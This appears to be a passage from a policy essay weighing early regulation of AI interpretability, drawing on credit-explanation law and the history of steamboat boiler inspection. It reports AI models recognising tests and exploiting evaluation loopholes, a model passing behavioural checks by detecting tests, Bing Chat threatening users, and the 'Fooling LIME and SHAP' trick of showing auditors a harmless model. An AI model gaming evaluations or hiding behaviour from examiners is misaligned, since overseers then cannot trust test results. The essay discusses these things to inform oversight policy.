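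Even under a broadly worded duty, though, someone has to judge whether an assessment was good enough, and existing methods do badly at finding behaviours that a developer has trained a model to hide. An evaluator who looks inside a model and finds nothing may have fulfilled the duty but learned very little. The first premise is therefore right about a scan that a model must pass before its developer can sell it, but wrong about duties to examine a model, record the findings and publish them, which lawmakers can describe without knowing which method is best.

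Anyone who wants rules to wait until the science is mature also has to explain who will declare it mature. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) found no established process for reaching scientific consensus on AI policy and proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, create one. The United Nations has since formed a scientific panel on AI, though Bommasani thought its exact function was still unclear. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had published six assessments in 37 years, or about one every six years. At that pace, a panel on AI would not finish its first assessment within the five years of the worked example.

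Unless the standard of evidence is agreed in advance, a sceptic can always ask for another study. A blueprint of the kind the seventeen researchers proposed in 2024 would help. For example, a legislature could decide now to require a scan once two independent teams have measured its false-alarm rate at below 1% on models they had never seen. Researchers would then know what they had to show, and companies would know what to prepare for.

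### What an early rule leaves behind

Some first-hand evidence supports the second premise. Amodei reports that fixed lists of requirements have gone wrong several times in Anthropic's voluntary safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the effort, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. The 95% figure is probably his impression. But a company that knows its own models should be better placed than a legislature to choose the right requirements, and it can revise them much faster.

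The same thing could have happened with interpretability. Sparse autoencoders attracted a lot of attention in 2024, and a law written that year might well have required companies to use them. By 2025, Google DeepMind's team was already moving effort away from them, but companies would still have had to run the autoencoders and file the results.

False assurance may do more damage than wasted effort. In the worked example, a useless scan costs only the 10 a year that companies spend on it. Suppose it also makes people careless enough to cause extra harm worth 10 a year. The repealable rule is then worth

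0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 20 = 28

which is less than the 32 from waiting, if the knowledge comes anyway. Any carelessness that costs more than about 3.3 a year is enough to reverse the result.

The problem with this premise is that practices also become entrenched when there are no rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in the same month as his veto, uses the history of the internet to argue that early choices about design and governance can shape a technology for a long time. The report counts prediction, modelling and historical comparison as evidence, alongside observed harms, and recommends policies that generate more evidence. If developers spend the next few years building systems without providing for outside access to a model's internals, adding that access later will cost more. A company's voluntary safety document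 can also falsely reassure the public as easily as a legal test can.

A bad voluntary practice is easier to change than a bad law. Lawmakers can narrow this difference by giving a rule an expiry date. A useless rule then lapses without a repeal vote, unless lawmakers vote to renew it.

### Whether the evidence will come by itself

Interpretability has improved without any mandate. In little more than a year, researchers went from auditing a single model with a planted flaw to translating activations into plain text and testing tools on dozens of models. The third premise is right to that extent. But hardly anyone has measured false-alarm rates or tested methods against models trained to evade them, and companies have less reason to pay for that work.

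Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make a more general case against the premise in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that holding regulation to too high a standard of evidence can make the evidence harder to obtain, because what researchers learn depends on what companies reveal and what researchers choose to study. They describe six ways this biases the available evidence.

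Selective disclosure by companies is the problem that bears most directly on interpretability. In February 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes became hostile and threatened users. Microsoft worked on fixing this behavior but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices that led to it, so other developers had little chance to learn from it. Most of what outsiders know about the internals of the strongest models comes from the developers' own documents, and the developers decide which findings to include.

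Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. A developer can train a model not to make openly harmful statements about a group of people and check whether the training worked. The same model may still associate that group with particular words and ideas in ways that are harder to detect. Benchmarks don't necessarily help. Casper and colleagues cite a review of harmlessness tests that found many of them mostly reflected a model's general capabilities.

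A clean record can mislead people about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed in 1986, and Casper and colleagues count that record among the reasons engineers neglected safety warnings. The fact that a model has never been caught deceiving anyone is similarly weak reassurance, especially if nobody has a good way to detect deception.

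The other three biases come from the people who do the research. AI researchers are concentrated in a few countries, so they may overlook problems elsewhere, such as caste discrimination in India. They also tend to care most about performance. An analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that values related to performance greatly outnumbered those related to users' rights and ethics. Companies that regulation would affect also produce or pay for much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries.

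They direct part of this criticism at the seventeen researchers, five of whom had company ties that the 2024 article did not disclose. A later note acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but an argument can be sound even if some of its authors would profit from it.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) partly tests the worry about industry by examining the sources cited in 2,664 comments that people and organisations sent to American agencies about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence than the rest, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. Companies were therefore not overwhelming regulators with studies through these comments. But the study covers only the evidence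 that reaches agencies, so it doesn't address the main complaint, which is that industry shapes the research itself.

Some knowledge about AI models can even become less reliable with time alone. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes safety testing before release less reliable. This is a good reason to fund methods that examine a model's internals. It also casts doubt on the assumption that regulators will know more next year than they do now.

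### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose that governments respond to limited scientific understanding with process regulation, which requires documentation, testing or reporting. They contrast it with substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, since these help produce the missing knowledge.

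The same distinction weakens Newsom's objection to size thresholds. The money or computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. That matters a great deal if crossing a threshold means a company can't release its model, but if the company only has to register the model, a badly placed threshold mainly creates some unnecessary paperwork.

Casper and colleagues list fifteen objectives for rules meant to produce evidence, and compare them with existing and proposed measures in seven jurisdictions as of February 2025. The European Union had gone furthest toward meeting them, and the United States had done little.

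| Objective | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Government institutes that study risks and evaluate systems | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Registration of the most advanced models | Yes | Partly proposed |
| 3. Documents on a model's intended behaviour and basic facts such as its scale | Yes | No |
| 4. Risk assessments by the developer | Yes | No |
| 5. Risk assessments by an independent third party | Partly | No |
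| 6. Reports on risks to society and plans to reduce them | Yes | No |
| 7. Reports on a model's uses and effects after release | Yes | No |
| 8. Documents on security measures | Yes | No |
| 9. Documents on computing resources | Partly | Partly proposed |
| 10. Documents on procedures for shutting a system down | Partly | No |
| 11. Access to these documents, in full for authorities and redacted for the public | Partly | No |
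| 12. Power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers | No | No |
| 13. Labels on AI-generated content | Partly | No |
| 14. Protection and incentives for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| 15. Prompt reports of serious incidents | Yes | No |

None of the seven had fully adopted independent risk assessments, and none let courts compare documents from different developers. The American column is now out of date because California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws.

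The list depends heavily on documents, and Casper and colleagues explain why companies won't write enough of them voluntarily. Lawyers commonly warn engineers not to put safety concerns in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use them in court. If every developer has to keep records that courts and the public can examine, a company can no longer protect itself by staying silent, and its best defence is to manage the risks well.

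A company that uses interpretability tools to scan its model and finds signs of deception creates a record that could hurt it later, while a rival that never looked has no such record to hand over. The disclosure requirement Amodei proposed in 2025 might make this worse, since companies would have to describe how they use interpretability but would not have to use it. A rule could remove the advantage of not looking by requiring every large developer to examine its model's internals in some way and report the results, with no penalty for bad ones.

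None of the fifteen objectives mentions interpretability, but several could produce the evidence it needs. Independent assessors, for example, would report their access and methods as well as their findings. A regulator could also ask developers how many internal alarms they investigated and how many turned out to be real. From those two numbers, the regulator could calculate the share of investigated alarms that were real, which published studies rarely include, but not how many flaws the method missed.

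In the worked example, suppose a reporting rule costs 1 for a year and shows whether the scan works. The government then requires the scan only if it works, so the expected result is 32 − 1 = 31. That is slightly less than the 34 from a repealable mandate, but the government can't get stuck requiring a useless scan. If it would fail to repeal a mandate for a useless scan more than one time in eight, the reporting rule is better.

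Casper and colleagues answer two objections. Companies may complain of the burden, but process rules are usually less burdensome than substantive ones, and leading developers have already promised to take some of the most demanding measures on the list. Others may fear that these rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that any later rule would be adopted because the new information had persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

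Their second answer is better than their first. Preparing fifteen sets of documents could take up much of the safety staff's time at a company, and few people understand a model's internals. Amodei's experience with requirements that absorb effort and miss the main risks applies to paperwork as well as tests. A government would do better to require a few reports that answer a specific question and drop any that nobody reads.

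### What a year of waiting costs

In the worked example, each year of delay lowers the expected value by 8, because it gives up a 40% chance of a gain of 20. A government that waits three years for free knowledge gets 16, and one that waits four years gets 8, which is worse than the permanent rule. Whether the fourth premise holds therefore depends on how long the wait lasts and how much happens in that time.

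In 2025, Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, which would be three to nine years earlier. He called this a race, and suggested that export controls on chips to China could give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use for interpretability.

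In his 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI of this kind was likely if scaling laws, the tendency of models to become more capable with more computing power, held for only another year or two. That would mean 2027 or 2028, at least two years before the earliest date he had given for a reliable scan. A government may well discount the forecast, because it extends a past trend and Amodei runs a company that sells AI. But even a government that gives the forecast only a one-in-four chance of being right has to take it seriously when considering a delay of several years.

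Suppose the period that matters is two years instead of five. If knowledge comes without a rule, waiting a year yields 8 and a repealable rule yields 10. If knowledge comes only from a rule, waiting a year yields 2 and a repealable rule still yields 10. The advantage of acting early is 2 in the first case and 8 in the second. These are the same as over five years, but they are a much bigger share of what the government can hope to gain.

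Fast progress also supports waiting in one way, because AI agents may speed up interpretability research as much as other research, and a method could mature in months. But a result from this year's models may not hold for next year's, so a test that passed every check could need checking again soon after it became law. Rapid change is therefore a better argument for rules that agencies can update than for having no rules.

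Legislation is also slow. If it takes two years to pass a law after the evidence arrives, a one-year wait becomes a three-year wait, and the value of waiting in the worked example falls from 32 to 16. A government that wants to wait for the science can avoid most of this loss by drafting the law while the research continues.

### What Amodei changed his mind about

In June 2026, Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". He still thought that transparency had been the right policy earlier, when nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He now wanted more because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that advanced models pose real risks to cybersecurity, and he believed that biological risks might soon follow. He compared powerful models to aeroplanes, which have to pass technical tests, and wanted the government to be able to block releases that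 fail to meet high safety standards. Anthropic's summary of its proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likewise states that transparency alone "is no longer sufficient".

Amodei changed his position on regulation in general but did not revise what he had said about interpretability, which the 2026 essay does not mention. Anthropic's proposed framework does not require examining a model's internals. Amodei now thinks the drawbacks of waiting are too great, but he has not claimed that the scan he described in 2025 is ready.

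It is a little odd that Anthropic would require independent evaluation, even though that field is immature, but has not proposed even a modest duty concerning interpretability. One reasonable defence is that when an evaluator tests whether a model can find security holes, other people can check that the holes are real, whereas nobody has an equally good check on a scan that indicates deception. That defence is weaker for loss of control, one of the four risks that Anthropic wants evaluators to test for. A model that behaves well only because it recognises the test could pass any examination of its outward behaviour, so evaluators may need access to its internals to test for this risk at all.

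Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. That suspicion is understandable because a large developer can absorb the cost of compulsory testing more easily than a small one. It fits Amodei's 2025 position on interpretability less well. He argued against requiring developers to scan their models, although Anthropic had invested heavily in the field and such a law would probably have hurt its competitors more than Anthropic. If Anthropic meets its 2027 target for interpretability, the reason he gave in 2025 for not requiring scans will no longer apply.

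## Duties to explain decisions, written before the methods were ready

Several laws already require companies to explain automated decisions, although nobody has a reliable way to explain every complex model. These laws offer a test of the claim that a premature mandate locks in poor practice or gives false assurance. Credit is a useful example because both American and European law cover it.

### What the laws require

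Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse an application, close an account or decline to raise a credit limit. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), explains that under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders must give the principal reasons and can't just tell applicants that their score was too low. The official commentary adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to disclose that, even if the applicant can't see what a car has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

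This duty was feasible when Congress passed it. A lender that added up points on a scorecard could read the reasons for a decision off the card. The duty became hard to meet only when lenders adopted models that nobody can read that way.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, is a better test. LIME, a popular method for explaining a model's decisions, appeared the same year, and its main rival, SHAP, followed in 2017. An EU directive from 1995 had already given people a right to know the logic behind automated decisions about them. Under the GDPR, which replaced it, they can ask a company for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a significant decision it makes about them solely by automated means. They can usually also put their case, contest the result and have a person step in. A lender can't avoid these duties by buying its scores from another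 company. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The EU AI Act of 2024 classes most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Article 13 requires the system's supplier to design it so that a bank can interpret its output and use it properly, and to provide instructions for doing so. Article 86 gives applicants the right to ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, but only where other EU law doesn't already give them that right. The EU has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, so there is little experience with either article.

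None of these laws names a method for explaining decisions. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) observes that few regulations define what counts as a sufficient explanation, and that most don't specify how to evaluate one.

### One refused loan

Suppose a lender's model estimates each applicant's risk of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. Everyone starts at 4%. A recent missed payment adds 5 percentage points. High debts and a new job together add 8, but either one alone adds nothing. An applicant with all three has an estimated risk of 17%, so the lender refuses the loan.

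A real model might combine hundreds of inputs in ways nobody can put into a sentence, so the lender would have only the 17%. Because the law requires reasons, the lender uses a post-hoc explanation to get them.

SHAP compares the applicant with a reference applicant and divides the difference in risk among the factors. It adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the result. If the reference applicant has none of the three factors, the difference is 13 points. The missed payment gets 5. The other 8 points appear only once both debts and the new job have been added, so whichever comes second gets all 8. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 4 on average.

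The lender could instead remove one factor at a time and see what happens to the decision:

| Factor | SHAP's share | Risk without this factor | Decision without this factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 5 points | 12% | Refused |
| High debts | 4 points | 9% | Approved |
| New job | 4 points | 9% | Approved |

SHAP ranks the missed payment first, but the lender would have refused the applicant even without it. The applicant would have got the loan with lower debts or a longer time in the job. Both accounts describe the model correctly, but the phrase "principal reason" doesn't specify which one the lender should give. A letter could list all three factors here. When a model has hundreds of inputs, the lender has to leave most of them out, and the choice of method affects which ones the applicant hears about.

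The choice of reference applicant can also change the main reason, even when the applicant and the model stay the same. If the lender uses a reference applicant who also has a new job, SHAP assigns 0 points to the job and 8 to the debts, so the debts become the main reason.

The lender then turns the factors into the phrases it uses in its letters. Regulation B includes sample forms that list common reasons, but a lender may not pick the closest one if it isn't the real reason. If a credit bureau's report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name the bureau, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. A letter based on a bad explanation looks as authoritative as one based on a good explanation.

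### Deceiving the explanation methods

LIME makes many altered copies of an application, records the model's answer to each, and fits a simple formula to those answers. If f is the lender's model and g the simple formula, LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(x′)[f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where x′ is an altered copy, π gives more weight to copies that resemble the real application, and Ω penalises complicated formulas. The weights in g serve as the explanation.

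Altered copies often look unlike anything a real person would submit, such as an application from a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this to build models that discriminate without appearing to. Each one combined a biased model f with a harmless model ψ:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

Real applicants therefore got the biased decision, while the explanation method mostly received the harmless one. The researchers trained a standard classifier of 100 decision trees to tell the two kinds of input apart.

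Slack and colleagues tried this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants, holding back a tenth of each set for testing. In the loan data, the biased model decided purely by gender, and the harmless one used loan payments relative to income. They report that the standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as an important factor for any test case.

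A lender would have to cheat deliberately to do this, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary explanations are wrong. But it does show that a regulator who can only send a model inputs and read its answers shouldn't rely on these methods to rule out discrimination. An examiner with access to the lender's code would be much more likely to notice the second model.

### Methods that disagree

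Even an honest lender can get conflicting explanations of the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

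The researchers measured disagreement in several ways. The simplest measure is the share of top factors that two explanations have in common, so two lists of four factors that share three score 0.75. Other measures also compare the order of the factors and whether each counted for or against the applicant. The six explanation methods often disagreed across four datasets and eight models.

In a separate survey, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to choose between them. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. Both samples are small, and the interviews counted people who had run into disagreement, not refused applicants who got a wrong reason. Still, a lender with two conflicting explanations and no agreed way to choose can send the applicant whichever is less embarrassing.

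Later research has offered partial remedies. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would make the lender's choice of method matter less, but methods that agree can still be wrong in the same way. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack that Slack and colleagues published six years earlier. Ramachandram and colleagues recommend models that people can understand from the start, where these perform well enough, and warn that post-hoc explanations can create unwarranted confidence in opaque models.

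Requiring lenders to use LIME or SHAP in 2018 would have been a mistake. The GDPR and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act avoided it by not specifying a method. They are less effective at preventing false assurance, since a lender can send a plausible but wrong reason that the applicant usually cannot check.

### The €10 phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract at €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached its result, the company gave her a score and said it had weighted certain data about her equally.

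The score suggested her credit was very good. A court in Vienna later saw clear signs that this information did not match the facts, because the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet argued that it need not disclose more because its method was a trade secret, and the mismatch had little to do with immature science.

An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided the company had already done enough. She went back to court, and an expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended that she receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

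The Vienna court asked the CJEU what the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The company must give it in a concise and intelligible form, however complex its system is. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, but the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

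The last option suits the refused loan well. The lender could tell the applicant that with lower debts, the risk would have been 9% and the loan would have been approved. Most people can understand that, and an examiner can check it by running the model again with lower debts. The explanation is still partial because it leaves out the missed payment, and its usefulness depends on the lender choosing a change the applicant could realistically make.

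The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy now has to show the information to the regulator or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. This gives someone outside the company a chance to compare the explanation with the system.

The case gives some support to people who worry about vague duties. Almost nine years after the EU adopted the GDPR, and more than five after CK's first court victory, judges were still working out what "meaningful information" meant. Even then, the CJEU only interpreted the law and left the Vienna court to decide the dispute, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Few people would litigate for years over a €10 phone contract. But the ruling binds courts across the EU, and within weeks Austria's data protection authority,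 the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), had written to the trade body for financial service firms about it.

### American guidance since 2022

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB said that a lender could not lawfully use a complex model unless it could give specific and accurate reasons for the model's decisions. Not understanding its own system was no defence. In a footnote, the bureau noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders had to be able to confirm the approximation was accurate, which might be impossible for some models.

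This put the burden of immature science on lenders instead of applicants. In *CFPB issues new circular on application of ECOA adverse action notice requirements*, a commentary on the legal news site JD Supra, lenders' lawyers complained that the circular contained nothing to help lenders comply. The complaint was fair, because the bureau required lenders to validate their explanations but set no test for doing so, and practitioners had not agreed on one.

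In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew the circular, another circular on refusal notices, and 65 other guidance documents. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), gives general reasons, mainly that guidance should reduce the burden on companies and that the bureau was cutting back enforcement. The notice does not single out the circular's reading of the law as wrong, and it describes the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

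The duty to give specific reasons is in the Act, so the CFPB cannot abolish it by withdrawing guidance. The requirement that reasons match the factors actually scored is in the commentary on Regulation B, which an agency can change more easily. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued in October because the bureau had eliminated or narrowed three other long-standing protections for borrowers in Regulation B.

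The newest federal document on the subject is a framework for bank examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in November 2026 for reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework covers credit decisions, and the OCC acknowledges in it that opaque systems can make outcomes harder to explain. The framework does not change banks' legal duties or add enforceable requirements.

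Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework ignores the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The law already requires such explanations in most cases. Audits would add more, because an auditor can test whether the reasons given in thousands of letters match the model, while an applicant sees only one letter.

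American policy on credit models has become looser while the science has improved. That change had more to do with a new administration's view of regulation than with an argument that rules should wait for better methods.

### What applicants and lenders gained

Without a right to ask, CK would probably never have learned that the score she received did not match the decision. Reasons also help people who don't go to court. Someone who learns that a missed payment counted against them can check whether they missed it. The CFPB's circular lists this among the purposes of the American duty, along with discouraging discrimination, because lenders know they will have to explain their decisions.

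The duties also give lenders a reason to choose simpler models. For financial risk scoring, Ramachandram and colleagues suggest rule-based models or models with monotonic constraints, which could guarantee, for example, that higher debts never lower an applicant's estimated risk. Their advice doesn't show what lenders did, but Amodei's remark that the law keeps opaque models out of mortgage lending suggests a real effect. Simpler models may be less accurate, though the difference may be small.

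It is harder to show that the laws led to better explanation methods. The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed used these methods partly to explain models to customers, and a legal duty gives a company more reason to do that. But they also used the methods to understand their own models, which they would have wanted to do anyway, so one can reasonably claim only that the duties added to existing demand.

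On balance, these laws are evidence against waiting for mature methods before requiring companies to give reasons. If European lawmakers had waited for a method that could reliably explain any model, people in the EU would still have no right to an explanation. The American and EU duties would work better with an agreed test for explanations and someone responsible for running it.

### Looking for hidden dangers

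A duty to inspect a model for hidden dangers differs from a duty to explain its decisions. A lender explaining a refusal already knows the decision and the data behind it, and can change one fact and run the model again. An examiner looking for a backdoor doesn't know what input would trigger it, or whether there is one. Orgad and colleagues question whether anyone can audit for backdoors by testing a model only from the outside. They also say that a doctor needs to know which features of a case led to a diagnosis, while a policymaker needs a summary of how the whole system behaves. Accurate letters to every refused applicant would not give the policymaker that summary.

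A person who gets a bad explanation for a refused loan knows about the refusal and has a reason to complain, but nobody is notified when an inspection misses a backdoor. A duty to inspect therefore can't rely on individuals to enforce it. It needs examiners, and known error rates matter much more than they do for a duty to explain.

Applied to large language models, the strict rule in the CFPB's circular against using models that nobody can explain would in practice ban the product. A bank that can't explain a complex model can usually go back to a simpler one and keep lending, but the developer of a large language model has no simpler model that does the same job.

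Two lessons from credit carry over to large language models. The first comes from the experiment by Slack and colleagues, in which rigged models behaved well whenever the input looked like a test. Large language models can sometimes recognise tests too, so their examiners also need evidence beyond the model's answers.

AI developers have legitimate reasons not to publish their models' weights and activations, much as Dun & Bradstreet had reasons not to publish its formula. The CJEU required the company to show the protected information to a regulator or court. Legislators could set up a similar procedure for model internals.

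## Historical cases where safety research came before the rules

Lawmakers gave people a right to reasons for credit decisions before anyone could reliably explain a complex model. By contrast, the American government paid for safety research on steam boilers, aircraft and cars years before it enforced effective safety rules for them. These three cases show what the research contributed to the rules and what harm the delay caused.

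### Exploding boilers

Steamboats opened up the American interior in the early nineteenth century, but their boilers often exploded. In the three decades after 1816, 185 boats blew up on western rivers such as the Ohio and the Mississippi, and 45 blew up elsewhere in the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Some engineers had only three months' training. To get more power, some stacked heavy wrenches on the safety valve to keep it shut, according to *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008).

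Sensible advice on preventing boiler explosions was available by 1817, when a committee of the British House of Commons blamed them on bad construction, poor materials and a gradual build-up of pressure. It recommended official inspection, two safety valves on each boiler and a proof test, in which an inspector puts the boiler under extra pressure to see whether it holds. After the steamboat Aetna exploded in New York harbour in 1824, killing 13 people, a committee in Congress copied these recommendations word for word. The House of Representatives had little time left in its session and knew almost nothing about boilers, so it dropped the matter.

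In February 1830 the Helen McGregor blew up at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. Later that year the US Treasury agreed to pay for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted applied science. Alexander Dallas Bache, a young professor who designed the experiments, put their cost at about $1,500. Historians usually call this the first federal research grant.

Bache's team built a small glass boiler, so that they could watch the water, and a larger iron one inside a brick furnace. They used them to check what steamboat engineers believed about explosions:

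- Many engineers thought that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. The team showed that the water did not break down.
- Another theory held that water pumped into a boiler full of very hot steam would flash into more steam and burst it. In the experiments the pressure fell, and it fell further when they added more water.
- Western steamboat men believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. The team took boilers to an abandoned quarry, raised the pressure slowly, and blew them up anyway.

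These results made regulation more practical. If boilers burst because the pressure exceeds the strength of the iron, an inspector can measure the pressure and test the iron, but can do little about a mysterious gas. A second team, under the chemist Walter Johnson, built a machine to measure the strength of iron and copper at high temperatures.

The Institute reported on explosions in 1836 and on materials in 1837. It recommended inspection, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties. *Alexander Dallas Bache*, a biography, quotes the 1836 report at length. Bache worried about "untimely or ill-directed interference" with a valuable industry, but thought the time for rules had come and the remaining question was how to make them "most efficient and complete".

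### A weak law and a stronger one

Congress did not act on the report at first. The Senate passed a bill in January 1838, but the House refused to pass it. After the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati in April, killing about 150 people, the House passed a bill within months.

The 1838 law required owners to have their boilers inspected twice a year but gave inspectors no standard to apply. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that owners paid $5 for each inspection, which was the inspector's only income, and that many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The U.S. Congress also made an explosion evidence of the owner's negligence, but few people sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages. Congress barred inspectors from having an interest in the manufacture of engines or boilers, but even independent inspectors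 could not achieve much without a test to apply.

The Institute had finished its report two years earlier and had recommended minimum standards. Congress had this knowledge but left it out of the law, so immature science was not to blame for this failure.

In August 1852, the U.S. Congress required inspectors to test every boiler each year by filling it with water and raising the pressure. For high-pressure boilers, the test pressure was one and a half times the working limit. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits during this test instead of exploding. A new boiler 42 inches across, with good iron plates a quarter of an inch thick, had a working limit of 110 pounds per square inch, so it was tested at 165.

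Inspectors had to rate other boilers by comparing their strength with this standard. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is

s = pD / 2t

where p is the pressure, D the diameter and t the thickness of the plate. The standard boiler therefore carried a stress of 110 × 42 / 0.5 = 9,240 pounds per square inch in service. A boiler 46 inches across, with the same plates, would reach that stress at about 100 pounds of pressure, so that would be its limit.

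This test meets most of the conditions for a compulsory test on an AI model. It gives a clear answer, two inspectors should get the same result, and neither needs the owner's opinion. The French already used it, and the 1817 committee had recommended it, before the Franklin Institute did its research. That research helped by showing that strength and pressure were the right things to measure.

Congress also created a Steamboat Inspection Service, whose inspectors had to understand engines or ships, and required engineers and pilots to get licences. According to Bernhardt, the Louisville inspectors certified 72 vessels and licensed 176 pilots and 263 engineers in their first three months.

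### The device that failed

One part of the 1852 law did come from laboratory research. Steam in a boiler gets hotter as its pressure rises, so an alloy that melts at the right temperature can serve as an alarm. French law already required plugs made of such an alloy. The Franklin Institute found that steam pressure squeezed some ingredients out of the alloy, changing its melting point, and Bache proposed protecting it inside a tube.

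Cadwallader Evans, an inventor in Pittsburgh, developed this idea into a device called a safety guard. The 1852 law required alloys that melted at set pressures. It did not name Evans's product, but the Treasury pushed inspectors to use it, and by 1855 hundreds of steamboats carried his guards. Engineers complained of false alarms and called the guards "intolerable nuisances". The government hired a chemist, James Booth, to make the alloy, but he could not produce a reliable version for the higher-pressure boilers.

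The Treasury kept defending the guard anyway, and in 1859 the government prosecuted an engineer for interfering with one. The guards disappeared in the early 1860s, and inspectors turned to simple tin plugs.

Bernhardt points out that engineers also disliked the guards because the devices threatened their independence and cost owners money, so some complaints may have been excuses. Even so, the episode is good evidence that officials can become attached to a method that works in a laboratory and keep requiring it after it has failed in use, which is one part of the argument for waiting to regulate. A cruder test in the same law did work, and this limited the damage.

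### How much safer the boats became

John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) is the best-known history of these laws. In Burke's account, an unregulated industry failed to protect the public, and deaths, public anger and the efforts of technically informed people gradually overcame the country's dislike of regulation.

Langlois and colleagues checked part of this story against new estimates of traffic on the western rivers. More people travelled each year, so a rising number of deaths did not necessarily mean that travel was getting more dangerous. Grouping their yearly figures gives the following rates:

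| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–31 | 4.0 | 29 |
| 1832–38 | 2.2 | 26 |
| 1839–45 | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| 1846–52 | 0.8 | 10.1 |
| 1853–60 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

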